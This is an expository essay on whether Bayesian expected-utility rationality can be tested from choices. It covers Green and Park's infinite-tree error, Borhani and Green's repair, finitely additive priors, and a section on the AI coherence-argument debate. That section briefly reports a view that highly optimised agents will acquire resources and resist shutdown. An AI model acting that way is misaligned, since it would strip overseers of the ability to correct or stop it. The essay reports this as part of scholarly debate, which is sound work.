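Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, uses imaginary signals of this kind to prove a general result. A researcher observes a large group of people who start with the same beliefs, and sees exactly what each believes after receiving a private signal, but doesn't know what they thought the signals meant or how they planned to respond to them. If there are finitely many states and the prior gives all of them positive probability, any later beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule.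 The rule excludes only changes that give positive probability to a state that previously had none.

Molavi traces the stricter tests in the literature to extra assumptions about what people expect. If people know the true probabilities of the signals, the average of their later beliefs must equal the prior. Shmaya and Yariv assume only that people consider a signal possible exactly when it can occur, which gives the weaker requirement that some weighted average of the later beliefs, with positive weights, equals the prior. The examples below test three patterns for a group that starts by giving *Tosca* a probability of 0.6.

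| Later probabilities | True signal probabilities known | Right list of signals | No actual signal ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for half the group, 0.7 for the rest | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 0.5 for half the group, 0.9 for the rest | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| 0.7 for everyone | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |

Green and Park's test makes the middle assumption, that the observation tree lists every observation the agent considers possible, but the agent may give these observations any positive probabilities.

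Laboratory subjects may not believe what the instructions say about how the evidence is produced. Shmaya and Yariv show that when nothing restricts subjects' beliefs about this, any behaviour fits standard updating, even apparent overconfidence and apparent reluctance to change one's mind. A subject who suspects that the experimenter has staged the evidence has good reason to react less than the instructions imply. One who thinks that the experimenter shows only the most telling evidence has reason to react more. Subjects might even learn something from the fact that they are shown evidence, regardless of its content.

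An experimenter can rule out many of these ideas by generating the information during the session, as Shmaya and Yariv suggest. If subjects see the contents of an urn and then watch someone draw a ball from it, they have little reason to imagine signals that can't occur or to think the experimenter chose the colour. The experimenter can also ask subjects in advance how they expect their beliefs to change. Molavi says that Bohren and Hauser extended Shmaya and Yariv's analysis by making such forecasts observable. A subject who forecasts a one-in-seven chance of ruling out *Tosca* has revealed the imaginary announcement.

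Evidence can also be vague. A critic might say only that *Tosca* is more likely than *Fidelio*, without telling the audience that any particular event has occurred. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025) extend Bayesian updating to such information and show that Bayesian agents may disagree. So if two subjects respond differently to the same vague remark, that alone doesn't show that either is irrational.

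### Known payoffs when the evidence is unknown

Known payoffs can make choices informative even if the researcher doesn't know what the agent observed. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) consider a researcher who knows the agent's utility for every sequence of actions in every state, but not its prior or its information. In one example, a firm chooses between two technologies. The right one pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3. The firm can also delay the choice, which multiplies its payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

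If the firm waits, it can get at most 5δ, whatever it learns. Tossing a coin between the technologies straight away would give it an expected payoff of 4 in either state, so waiting makes no sense if δ is below 4/5. If δ is 4/5 or more, waiting makes sense for a firm that considers the technologies equally good bets and expects to learn which is right.

The coin toss is an example of what de Oliveira and Lamba call a deviation rule, which replaces the agent's planned actions with others. The rule can depend on the agent's past actions but not its future ones. They prove that no prior and information can justify a sequence of actions if and only if a single deviation rule improves on that sequence in every state, without making the agent worse off anywhere else in the decision tree.

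Some sequences pass this test although they look foolish. For example, a project needs two rounds of investment that cost 1 each, and returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. A manager who invests once and then stops loses 1 whether conditions are good or bad, so she would have done better not to invest. But she may have had good news before the first round and bad news after it, so a single case of this behaviour cannot count against her.

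A researcher can test the Bayesian model with a large sample of managers in the same position. Those who pull back lose 1 each, and those who continue gain at most 2 each, so investing is worthwhile on average only if no more than two thirds pull back. De Oliveira and Lamba show that this bound is exact. If more than two thirds pulled back, the researcher could reject the model without knowing what any of the managers had learned.

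## Where the equivalence fails for infinite horizons

On an infinite tree, some consistent plans fit only priors that give positive probability to one particular infinite sequence, and many ordinary priors don't. This contradicts Green and Park's claim that a consistent plan on an infinite tree fits every full-support prior, as it does on a finite one.

### A bet that a coin will never land tails

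Suppose someone tosses a coin forever. At any point, an onlooker may have to choose between betting that the coin will never land tails (*a*) and not betting (*b*). She would choose *a* as long as every toss so far has landed heads, and *b* from the first tail on. Someone deciding whether to rely on a machine that has not yet broken down might follow the same plan.

The plan is consistent. After a run of heads, she would choose *a* if the next toss is heads and *b* if it is tails. She would not choose the same action in both cases, so she may choose either now. Once a tail has appeared, she would choose *b* whatever comes next, and she also chooses *b* now.

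Now suppose she thinks the coin is fair. The probability of n heads in a row is 1/2ⁿ, so endless heads has probability zero. Let Δ(h) be the weighted value of *a* at history h minus that of *b*. It is positive where she chooses *a* and negative where she chooses *b*. Every sequence except endless heads has a first tail on some toss, so

Δ(start) = Δ(T) + Δ(HT) + Δ(HHT) + … + the contribution of endless heads.

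Adding up infinitely many terms like this requires countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Every Δ on the right is negative because she chooses *b* after each of those histories. Endless heads contributes zero because its probability is zero. So Δ(start) is negative, and she should decline the bet before the first toss. Her plan is to take it, so no utility function fits the plan under this prior.

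The same happens if she considers every bias of the coin from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of n heads in a row is then 1/(n + 1), which falls much more slowly than for a fair coin but still tends to zero.

A suspicious onlooker can have this plan. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to a coin with heads on both sides and 1/2 to a fair coin. Endless heads then has probability 1/2, and these utilities fit:

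| | Endless heads | Any sequence with a tail |
|---|---|---|
| *a* (bet) | 2 | −1 |
| *b* (no bet) | 0 | 0 |

Before the first toss, the bet is worth ½ · 2 − ½ · 1 = 0.5. After one head it is worth 1, after two heads 1.4, and its value rises towards 2 as the run of heads continues. After any tail it is worth −1.

An infinite sequence with positive prior probability is called an atom. The plan fits a full-support prior exactly when endless heads is an atom. If endless heads has probability q, we can make the bet worth 2/q under endless heads and −1 otherwise, so its weighted value after any run of heads is at least 1. We can therefore infer something about her beliefs from her choices without knowing anything about her utilities, which is impossible with any plan on a finite tree.

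### The step that fails

Green and Park work forward through the tree, assigning values to an action as they go. Each value is the average of the next ones, so the values form a martingale. They never exceed 2, and by a standard theorem, a martingale with an upper bound almost surely converges, meaning that it settles to a finite value except on a set of sequences with probability zero. Green and Park take these limits as the utilities of the actions.

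They then assumed that the conditional expectation of the limit equals the value they had assigned at each history. The theorem doesn't guarantee this. For the coin plan and a fair coin, their rules give these values along the run of heads:

| History | Probability | Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Probability × value of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| H | 1/2 | 1 | −3 | −1.5 |
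| HH | 1/4 | 1.5 | −7.5 | −1.875 |
| HHH | 1/8 | 1.75 | −16.75 | −2.09 |

Once a tail appears, the values stop changing. *b* is worth 1 if the first tail comes on the first toss, 1.5 if it comes on the second, and 1.75 if it comes on the third. So *b* has a utility between 1 and 2 on every sequence that contains a tail. Its expected utility at the start is therefore 4/3, but its starting value in the proof was −1.

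The missing amount is −7/3, the limit of the last column. At every finite stage, a large negative value on the run of heads balances the positive values elsewhere. Each extra head halves the run's probability but slightly more than doubles the value of *b*, so the product doesn't vanish. In the limit, the run has probability zero and its contribution disappears. The expected utility of *a* is still 0, as intended in the proof, so *b* now has the higher expected utility at the start and the plan doesn't fit.

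A martingale keeps its expectation in the limit if it is uniformly integrable. This means we can choose a single cut-off K so large that, at every stage, values beyond K in either direction contribute almost nothing to the expectation. The values of *b* violate this condition because, however large K is, the run of heads eventually takes *b* below −K, and from then on that run contributes more than 2 to the expectation in absolute terms.

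### Which claim is withdrawn

Borhani and Green credit Shmaya and Yariv with finding the error and providing a counterexample. They cite the counterexample as a personal communication and don't print it, so the coin example above is a reconstruction and may differ from the original.

It is false that a consistent plan on an infinite tree fits *every* full-support prior with a utility function that is bounded above. The coin plan is a counterexample even if utilities have no lower bound, because the infinite sum of negative terms leaves *b* ahead in any case. Green and Park's theorem that every Bayes-rationalisable plan is consistent still holds, since its proof compares a history only with its finitely many successors. Their construction also remains valid on finite trees. They claim less in their introduction than in their theorems, describing the equivalence as proved for finitely many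 states and leaving open whether it extends further.

Green and Park also stated a weaker theorem, that a consistent plan fits *some* full-support prior with a utility function bounded on both sides. Its proof starts with the utility function from the false theorem and rescales the prior to remove very low utilities. Rescaling can't produce the atom that the coin plan requires, because anything that had probability zero before still has probability zero.

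In the bibliography of a later version of their paper, Borhani and Green say the counterexample refutes both theorems in Green and Park's 1995 working paper. But for the weaker theorem as stated in the 1994 draft, only the proof fails. Borhani and Green's repair proves the result for plans without ties.

### Borhani and Green's repair

The 2016 version of their paper proves that a single-valued plan on an infinite tree, with finitely many possible observations at each step, satisfies one-step consistency if and only if some prior and bounded utility function fit it. The prior can always be purely atomic, with all its probability on a countable set of sequences.

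To construct the prior, suppose that the agent rejects action c at history h. If it chose c after every possible next observation, consistency would require it to choose c at h. So there is a next observation after which it also rejects c. Repeating this argument indefinitely gives an infinite sequence through h along which the agent never chooses c from h onward.

The construction has three steps:

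1. For every history h and every action c that the agent rejects there, pick one such sequence and call it the witness for (h, c).
2. List the witnesses so that those for earlier histories come before those for their continuations. Give them probabilities 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on. Each probability is then larger than all the later ones combined.
3. In the witness for (h, c), give an action utility 1 if the agent chooses it at h or anywhere later along that sequence. Give it utility 0 otherwise.

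Two witnesses may be the same sequence, so Borhani and Green label each one to distinguish them. The agent never observes the label, and we can average over it to get a utility that depends only on the sequence.

We can check this by comparing the action x that the agent chooses at h with a rejected action c. Among the witnesses that pass through h, those for h or an earlier history all give x utility 1, so c does no better than x under any of them. The witness for (h, c) gives c utility 0, so its full probability adds to x's advantage over c. Only witnesses for later histories can give c higher utility than x, and their combined probability is too small to offset that advantage. Every history has at least one witness passing through it, so the prior also has full support.

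In the coin example, the sequence of endless heads is the witness for rejecting the bet's alternative after any run of heads. The construction therefore makes this sequence an atom, a single outcome with positive probability, as the plan requires.

### Plans with ties

Another repair, which also covers ties, adapts the finite construction with its shortfalls d(a, h). On an infinite tree, the extra amounts of 1 could add up without limit, so we list the histories in some order and use 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which keeps the total finite.

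For each action a and history h, let

T(a, h) = d(a, h) + all the extra amounts at h and at later histories that begin with h.

Each total T(a, h) is the sum of T(a, hy) over the next observations y. When there are finitely many next observations, a standard extension theorem extends such totals to a countably additive measure over infinite sequences. The extra amounts are the same for every action, so the actions with the smallest total at h are those with zero shortfall, which are exactly the ones in the plan.

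We get a prior by adding the measures for all the actions to any full-support measure and scaling the result so that it sums to one. Each action's utility is minus the density of its measure relative to this prior. This density is bounded because the prior includes a share of each action's measure. So every consistent plan, with or without ties, fits some full-support prior and some bounded utility function.

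This also shows why we can't choose the prior freely. On a finite tree, any full-support prior gives every endpoint positive probability, so a large enough utility difference can account for any shortfall there. On an infinite tree, the shortfall can accumulate on sequences with prior probability zero. In the coin example, the agent rejects *b* only while the run of heads continues, so all of *b*'s initial shortfall ends up on the sequence of endless heads. A fair-coin prior gives that sequence probability zero, so accounting for the shortfall would require an infinite utility difference.

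### Natural priors and atomic ones

A purely atomic prior can be nothing like the beliefs we would naturally attribute to the agent. Borhani and Green consider someone who can bet that a coin favours heads and does so whenever more than half the tosses so far have landed heads. Suppose she thinks the coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with equal probability, and a small charge for betting makes her decline when the record is even. This prior explains her plan well, but it gives every individual sequence probability zero, so it has no atoms.

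The repaired theorem implies that a prior on countably many sequences fits the same plan. Someone with that prior has a list of particular infinite sequences, and after each toss she crosses off the ones that no longer match. She doesn't think of the tosses as coming from a coin with a fixed bias. Borhani and Green compare this with the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem in logic, by which a first-order theory in a countable language that has an uncountable model also has a countable one. They conclude that their theory is weak in a similar way.

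An atomic prior that fits a plan doesn't show that the agent believes in atoms, because only some plans, such as the bet on endless heads, require an atomic prior.

Borhani and Green require bounded utility because Bayesian theory separates beliefs from tastes, so an agent's utilities should yield a definite preference whatever its beliefs are. Unbounded utilities might not. The St. Petersburg gamble, for example, pays 2ⁿ units if the first tail comes on toss n, so it has infinite expected utility under a fair coin although every prize is finite. Savage's axioms also imply bounded utility. Borhani and Green's construction meets the requirement because it needs only the utilities 0 and 1.

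### Why finite data never show the failure

Suppose the experimenter stops after N tosses, so that a state is a list of N results. The coin plan then fits any full-support prior p. Let p(Hᴺ) be the probability of N heads, and let the bet have utility 2/p(Hᴺ) after N heads and −1 after any other list, while declining has utility 0. After any run of heads, the possible win contributes 2 to the weighted value of the bet and the possible losses subtract less than 1, so the onlooker bets. After any tail, she declines.

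This works for every N, so no experiment of finite length can rule out a fair-coin prior. But the utilities change with N. If losing costs one unit wherever a tail appears, the bet has to bring more than the following gain for her to take it at the start:

| Tosses | Gain needed, fair coin | Gain needed, every bias equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 |
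| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 1,000 |

Every finite part of a plan can fit a prior that the whole plan doesn't fit, because no single finite utility works for the whole sequence of experiments.

Independent information about utility changes this. If the experimenter knows that the utility gained by winning is at most 1,000 times the utility lost by losing, and that this loss is the same whenever the tail comes, ten tosses are enough to rule out the fair coin, and 1,000 are needed to rule out the prior on which every bias is equally likely. Without such a limit, the failure matters only for claims about an idealised agent whose choices we know at infinitely many histories.

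### Priors that are only finitely additive

The argument against the fair-coin prior relied on adding up infinitely many contributions. Some Bayesians reject countable additivity, the rule that permits this, and require only finite additivity, under which the probabilities of finitely many mutually exclusive events add up. One reason is that countable additivity rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. The tickets' probabilities would have to sum to one, but they sum to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is the same positive number.

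Under finite additivity, the onlooker can have her plan while giving endless heads probability zero. Suppose half her probability follows a fair coin, and she spreads the other half evenly over the sequences with exactly one tail. This second half gives probability zero to a tail on any particular toss, and also to endless heads. The bet *a* is now worth 2 if there is exactly one tail and −1 otherwise, while *b* is worth 0.

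Before the first toss, *a* is worth ½ · 2 − ½ · 1 = 0.5. It remains attractive after any run of heads, because the lottery half assigns every such run probability 1, while the fair-coin half assigns longer runs ever smaller probabilities. When the first tail comes, on whatever toss, the weight on the lottery half falls to zero. Under a fair coin, the probability of getting exactly one tail is zero, so *a* is now worth −1 and she switches to *b*. The conclusion that the plan reveals an atom therefore depends on countable additivity.

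She gives probability 1/2 to there being exactly one tail, but if she learned which toss produced the first tail, she would lower that probability to zero, whichever toss it was. Probabilities are conglomerable over a partition if the probability of every event lies between its lowest and highest conditional probabilities given the parts. Hers are not conglomerable when the parts are endless heads and each possible position of the first tail, so she violates the sure-thing principle on an infinite partition. She takes the bet now, although she would decline it given any one of those parts.

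This can cost her money. If a unit of utility is worth a dollar and she starts without the bet, she would pay 40 cents to take it. After the first tail, she would pay another 90 cents to get rid of it. She gives probability one to a tail appearing eventually, so she can foresee ending up without the bet and $1.30 poorer. A defender of finite additivity can reply that she never knows when the loss will come, and that on every finite tree she chooses as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would, but she is still certain that the loss will come.

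Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, showed that such failures are general. Any finitely additive probability is a mixture of a countably additive part and a part that resembles the fair lottery. Conglomerability can fail by at most the weight of the lottery-like part, and if the probability covers a rich enough collection of events, some failures come arbitrarily close to this limit. The onlooker gives that part a weight of 1/2, and her probability of exactly one tail differs from each of her conditional probabilities by 1/2, the maximum for that weight.

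Savage's axioms yield only finite additivity, so his proof of the sure-thing principle covers only finite partitions. To get the countable version, theorists add an axiom called monotone continuity. It applies to any sequence of shrinking events with no state common to all of them, and requires that making an act's consequence worse on an event far enough along the sequence not reverse a strict preference. The onlooker violates this axiom because she gives probability 1/2 to every event of the form "exactly one tail, after toss n", although these events shrink in this way as n grows.

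Borhani and Green say that their results still hold for finitely additive priors. The direction that constructs a prior clearly does, because a countably additive prior is also finitely additive. In the other direction, a plan that fits a prior must be consistent as long as each observation has finitely many possible values, because the proof then adds only finitely many terms. This can fail when an observation has infinitely many possible values. If someone announced the toss on which the first tail appeared, the onlooker would choose *b* after every possible announcement but *a* before it, which violates one-step consistency.

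### Infinitely many sensible choices

Making infinitely many choices can cause problems for an agent even if its beliefs are countably additive, and even if it faces no uncertainty. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) describe an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many slices. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she can decide on all of them in finite time. She may keep whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden.

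Suppose the slices add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her utility, and expulsion subtracts 10. If her decisions about all the other slices are fixed, taking one more can't change whether she takes infinitely many, so it can't change whether she is expelled, and she is better off taking it. She reasons the same way about every slice, takes the whole apple and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every slice, and almost 1 if she had stopped after the first ten.

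If there were a million slices and she were expelled only for taking them all, the same reasoning would fail at the last slice. Having taken all the others, she would refuse that one because taking it would get her expelled. In the infinite case, no single slice determines whether she stays in Eden. A researcher who checked her decisions one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them, and she would still be expelled even if a million of them were changed.

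Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that Eve need not be irrational, but that she lacks a way to bind herself. If she could make all the decisions at once, she would choose a large finite number of slices, although no number would be best. They apply the same idea to Dutch book arguments, which treat a sure loss from a series of bets as evidence that someone's beliefs are defective. They argue that these arguments fail when there are infinitely many bets, because an agent may accept each bet sensibly and still lose overall. They take this to support the view that a reasonable agent could have unbounded utilities or beliefs that are not countably additive.

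That defence does not fully cover the onlooker. Eve loses through infinitely many decisions, but the onlooker loses through just two, when she takes the bet and then gives it up. Promising to keep the bet would not help her either, because after the first tail she would regard the bet as almost certainly lost. Her difficulty arises from her beliefs about the tail, which could be in any of infinitely many positions.

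Eve's trap depends on a payoff that changes abruptly at infinity. In many models of long-run choice, rewards are bounded and the agent discounts later ones, so decisions far enough in the future can change the total only slightly. Under this condition, if the agent can't improve a plan by changing any single decision, no other plan is better. Eve's penalty violates the condition because it depends entirely on the decisions she makes after any given point, however late that point is.

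In Green and Park's test, the agent acts only once, so the actions in its plan never combine into a joint result and this case does not arise.

### Why Hammond keeps his trees finite

Hammond's premises apply only to finite trees, and many reasonable agents could not satisfy them if they were extended unchanged to infinite ones. Suppose someone may name any whole number and receive that many dollars, and she always prefers more money. Whatever number she names, a larger one would have been better, so she has no best option. Yet under Hammond's behaviour rule, at least one option must be acceptable at every decision.

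His method derives a contradiction from this. Suppose her choice set contains $n. We can build another tree with the same feasible set in which she receives $n only by choosing it over $(n + 1) in a final decision. She would take the larger sum there, so by consequentialism $n can't be in the choice set of either tree. This applies to every n, so no amount is left for her to accept. The argument has the same form as his proof that preferences can't be cyclic, but here her preferences do form an ordering.

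Eve's case is also a problem for Hammond's account of regret. She can predict that taking every slice will have a consequence she regrets, even though each decision follows from complete and transitive preferences. If rationality required an agent to avoid predictable regret in every infinite tree, Eve would count as irrational because she prefers slightly more apple. Hammond avoids this result by restricting prerationality to finite trees, but he then makes no claim about what she should do.

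We can derive one-step consistency from the finite premises using only trees that contain the next observation, with "take *a* from here, whatever follows" as a consequence. An agent that satisfies these premises therefore has a consistent plan at every history, even in an endless tree. By the repaired theorem, some countably additive prior and bounded utility function fit that plan.

But the agent's own beliefs need not be countably additive. The onlooker with the lottery-like prior maximises expected utility in every finite tree, so she satisfies all of Hammond's premises. Her choices conflict only if someone offers to tell her the position of the first tail in a single announcement. No tree in Hammond's domain contains that offer, because its event node would need infinitely many branches.

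## Applying the test to an agent that acts on its environment

In Green and Park's test, the agent acts once, and its action does not affect what it observes. Most trained agents take a series of actions that affect what they observe next, and they collect rewards along the way. Each choice is then one step of a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action at every history, where a history includes the agent's own actions as well as its observations. One-step consistency is no longer a fair test, because an agent that maximises expected utility can violate it.

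Suppose the opera-goer thinks *Tosca* is 60% likely. *Tosca* is worth 10 to her, *Fidelio* 0 and an evening at home 4. Her ticket is at home, and she can learn the title only by walking to a kiosk, which lowers her utility by 1. If she makes the trip, she can go to the opera if it is *Tosca* and stay home if it is *Fidelio*, so her expected utility is 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 4 − 1 = 6.6. If she doesn't, her best option is to go to the opera without knowing the title, which has an expected utility of 6. So she walks to the kiosk. Whichever title she reads, she then goes home, either to fetch her ticket or to spend the evening there.

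Her choices, "out now, home after either title", violate one-step consistency, but they are the best she could make. She goes out to get information, and once she has it she has no reason to stay out.

The proof for finite trees fails here because it relies on each action's value being the average of that same action's later values. When actions have effects, the value of action a at history h is

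Q(h, a) = r(h, a) + Σ P(y | h, a) · max Q(hay, b),

where r is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over the next observations y, hay is the history that adds a and y to h, and the maximum is over the next actions b. The value of going out therefore depends on the best things she can do after going out, which may not include going out again. Her later preference for being at home also arises on a branch that she reaches only by leaving home.

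Richard Ngo points out in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that an agent may move from a known good state to a known bad one and back to gain information. This looks incoherent if we leave the agent's memories out of the description of its situation. If we include them, the agent hasn't returned to the same situation, because it has learned something.

### When utility may depend on the whole history

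Instead of testing one-step consistency, we could ask whether any utility function makes the policy optimal. If utility may depend on everything that happens, such a function exists for every deterministic policy.

For any such policy and a task with T steps, we can define a utility function that gives the agent one unit each time it does what the policy prescribes at the current history, and nothing otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets T units whatever it observes. Departing from it at any step loses a unit that the agent can't make up, because no later step gives more than one. The policy is therefore the only optimal one under every prior. If some actions can end the task early, we can make each reward larger than all the later ones combined, so that the agent never gains by departing from the policy to prolong the task.

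A robot that turns left on odd steps and right on even ones passes this test, as does one that walks into a wall until its battery runs out. In the basic setting, we excluded a utility function that values everything equally by requiring the agent's choices to be exactly the options that maximise utility. That requirement doesn't exclude the function constructed here, because it makes every alternative strictly worse. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) similarly points out that if a definition of agency allows any utility function, we can view any mechanism in a causal model as an agent.

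Green and Park's test avoids this result because it lets utility depend on the state but not on what the agent has observed. Any version of the test for an agent that acts repeatedly needs a similar restriction.

### The debate about coherence arguments

This triviality result is central to a dispute about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent that violates the constraints of probability and decision theory does worse by its own standards than it could have. He concluded that a highly optimised agent should look coherent to us, because strong enough optimisation should remove any such violations that humans could predict. Others add that such agents are likely to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

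Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. We therefore can't infer that a system has goals in the ordinary sense just because it maximises some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that this reasoning is technically sound, but argues that it leaves out an important connection between coherence and goals.

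Ngo, who largely sides with Shah, asks what the utility function is defined over. A traveller might pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has paid $150 to end up where she started if her utility function is defined over states of the world, but if it is defined over whole trajectories, she may like round trips. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires utility to be defined over states.

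Ngo also thinks that requirement would exclude reasonable goals. A writer may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any single moment may not show whether she has succeeded. Even utility over states may not exclude much behaviour, since the traveller comes back older, perhaps sunburned, and with new memories. We normally ignore such differences, but the theorems don't require an agent to. Ngo later wrote that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

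John Wentworth and David Lorell reply in *a simple toy coherence theorem* that coherence is about whether a system maximises utility over some specific thing. Their agent acts in a deterministic world and cares only about its state at a fixed final time. Suppose it can move to any city each day but always stays where it is. Staying in San Francisco is optimal only if San Francisco is at least as good a final city as Berkeley, and staying in Berkeley is optimal only if the reverse is true. The same applies to every pair of cities, so the policy is optimal only if the agent values all final cities equally.

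They agree that any policy is optimal for some rewards if we may choose the rewards at earlier steps freely. Setting those rewards to zero makes their theorem nontrivial. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that has to learn which state it is in, as the opera-goer does when she walks to the kiosk, and they acknowledge that their proof fails under this kind of uncertainty.

Another reply is that the way people build AI systems makes strange utility functions unlikely. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues against Shah that coherence arguments do give a reason to expect agents to favour certain outcomes consistently. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, scores actions with a numerical reward and so encodes an objective explicitly. If the reward depends on reaching Berkeley quickly,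 training will discourage round trips. This is a good reason to expect some trained agents to have simple goals, but it depends on facts about training that the theorems don't include.

Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) disputes an earlier step in the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that none of the theorems usually cited show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to choose a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem, for example, derive expected utility from axioms and don't involve dominated strategies. Arguments that an agent who breaks the axioms will lose money need further assumptions.

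Thornley concentrates on completeness, the axiom that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has what he calls a preferential gap. She might then trade the egg for the album, and later trade the album and a dollar for the egg, leaving her a dollar poorer than if she had kept the egg.

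Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she knows in advance which trades she will face and can reason backwards from them, this rule never requires her to act against her preferences. But she must remember past options, so she violates separability, much as McClennen's resolute agent does. One reader objected that the theorems are plainly relevant to coherence even if they don't establish exactly what Thornley's opponents need, and challenged him to describe a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences.

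According to Riley Harris's summary of *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Adam Bales rejects all three steps of the argument: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do.

As Shah points out, the claim that an agent maximises some utility function is consistent with any behaviour. Wentworth and Lorell correctly note that the claim becomes testable once we specify what the utility is about. A researcher testing a trained agent therefore has to decide in advance what its utility may depend on, and justify that choice without relying on the behaviour under test.

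### What a single run can show

Restricting utility isn't enough to make the theory testable if the researcher sees only what the agent actually did. Zambrano's *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* (2004) proves that any single sequence of actions and observations fits some prior and utility function when the researcher knows nothing about either. The result doesn't need history-dependent utilities, and it holds even though the agent's actions don't affect what it observes.

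In his example, someone decides each day whether to carry an umbrella, and the researcher records her choice and the weather. Her utility could be 1 when she has the umbrella in rain or leaves it at home in sunshine, and 0 otherwise. She could have given rain a probability of 3/4 on the mornings she carried it and sunshine a probability of 3/4 on the mornings she left it. These forecasts justify every choice and together define a single prior over sequences of weather. They need not be related to the weather that actually occurs.

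The finite theorem leads to a similar conclusion. One-step consistency compares a choice with the choices after every possible next observation, but a single run contains only one of these. The researcher can fill in each branch the agent never reached with an action different from the one it took next. Then, at each history along the actual path, no action is common to all the branches, so the completed plan is consistent and fits some prior and utility function. Even a long log of one run can't refute the theory. To test it, the researcher has to restart the agent and show it the observations it didn't get.

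Zambrano also asks whether knowing more about the agent's beliefs would help. Knowing which sequences of weather she considers possible does not necessarily help. But suppose we know that she ignores the order of wet and dry days, and that her prior is spread over all the possible long-run frequencies of rain. Her forecasts must then approach the frequency she observes, so we can no longer make up a new forecast for her each morning. Zambrano concludes that her choices may then fit no utility function that is independent of that frequency.

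Even a rejection based on many runs depends on the researcher's list of states. *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory* (Grabiszewski, 2016) notes that nobody can observe this list directly. After a rejection, Grabiszewski recommends looking for a different set of states, with probabilities over them, that would make the behaviour fit. In the kiosk example, this might mean asking whether the walker thought the performance could be cancelled, a possibility the researcher had left out.

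### What known payoffs restore

When the researcher knows the payoffs, expected utility theory rules out some behaviour even for an agent that explores. Zambrano credits the economist David Pearce with an early result of this kind, from 1984, which shows that the theory excludes strictly dominated strategies.

Suppose the agent might be in any of finitely many cases and has finitely many deterministic policies. Each policy has an expected total payoff in each case. A mixed policy picks one of these policies at random at the start. By the Wald–Pearce lemma mentioned earlier, a policy is optimal for some prior over the cases if and only if no mixed policy has a higher expected payoff in every case.

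If a mixture beats the policy in every case, it does better on average under any prior, and so does at least one of the policies in it. The original policy therefore isn't optimal for any prior. Conversely, suppose no mixture beats the policy in every case. We can treat each policy's payoffs across the cases as the coordinates of a point, with the mixtures filling the space between the points. We can then draw a flat boundary through the policy's point, with all the mixtures on or below it and everything that would beat the policy in every case above it. The slope of this boundary gives each case a weight of zero or more, and scaling the weights to sum to one gives a prior for which the policy is optimal.

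The smallest useful example is a slot machine with two arms, exactly one of which pays 1 whenever the agent pulls it. The other always pays nothing. The agent has two pulls, and it cares only about its total winnings. These are the four policies that begin with arm 1:

| After arm 1 pays | After arm 1 fails | Total if arm 1 pays | Total if arm 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Switch | 2 | 1 |
| Stay | Stay | 2 | 0 |
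| Switch | Switch | 1 | 1 |
| Switch | Stay | 1 | 0 |

An agent that switches arms after a reward and stays after a failure earns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The opposite rule earns 2 and 1, which is better in both cases, so no prior can justify the agent's rule. A test of one-step consistency would have missed this mistake, because the agent's second pull depends on the result of its first.

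Always switching earns (1, 1). No single policy beats it in both cases, since the policy that earns (2, 1) only equals it when arm 2 pays. Staying after a success and switching after a failure earns (1, 2) if the agent begins with arm 2. If the agent chooses its first arm by a coin toss and then follows this rule, it expects (1.5, 1.5), which is more than always switching earns in either case. Always switching is therefore never optimal either, and we need the mixed policy to show it.

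Always pulling arm 1 earns 2 if arm 1 pays and 0 if it doesn't. No mixture of other policies strictly dominates this one, because none can earn more than 2 if arm 1 pays. Let p be the prior probability that arm 1 pays. Always pulling arm 1 has an expected payoff of 2p, while switching after a failure has an expected payoff of 2p + (1 − p). These are equal only if p = 1, so always pulling arm 1 is optimal only for an agent that is certain from the start that arm 1 pays.

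A full-support prior rules out that certainty. In a finite problem, a policy is optimal for some full-support prior if and only if no mixed policy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Thornley states this result as the complete class theorem and notes that it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Requiring full support excludes always pulling arm 1, because the policy (2, 1) is never worse and sometimes better.

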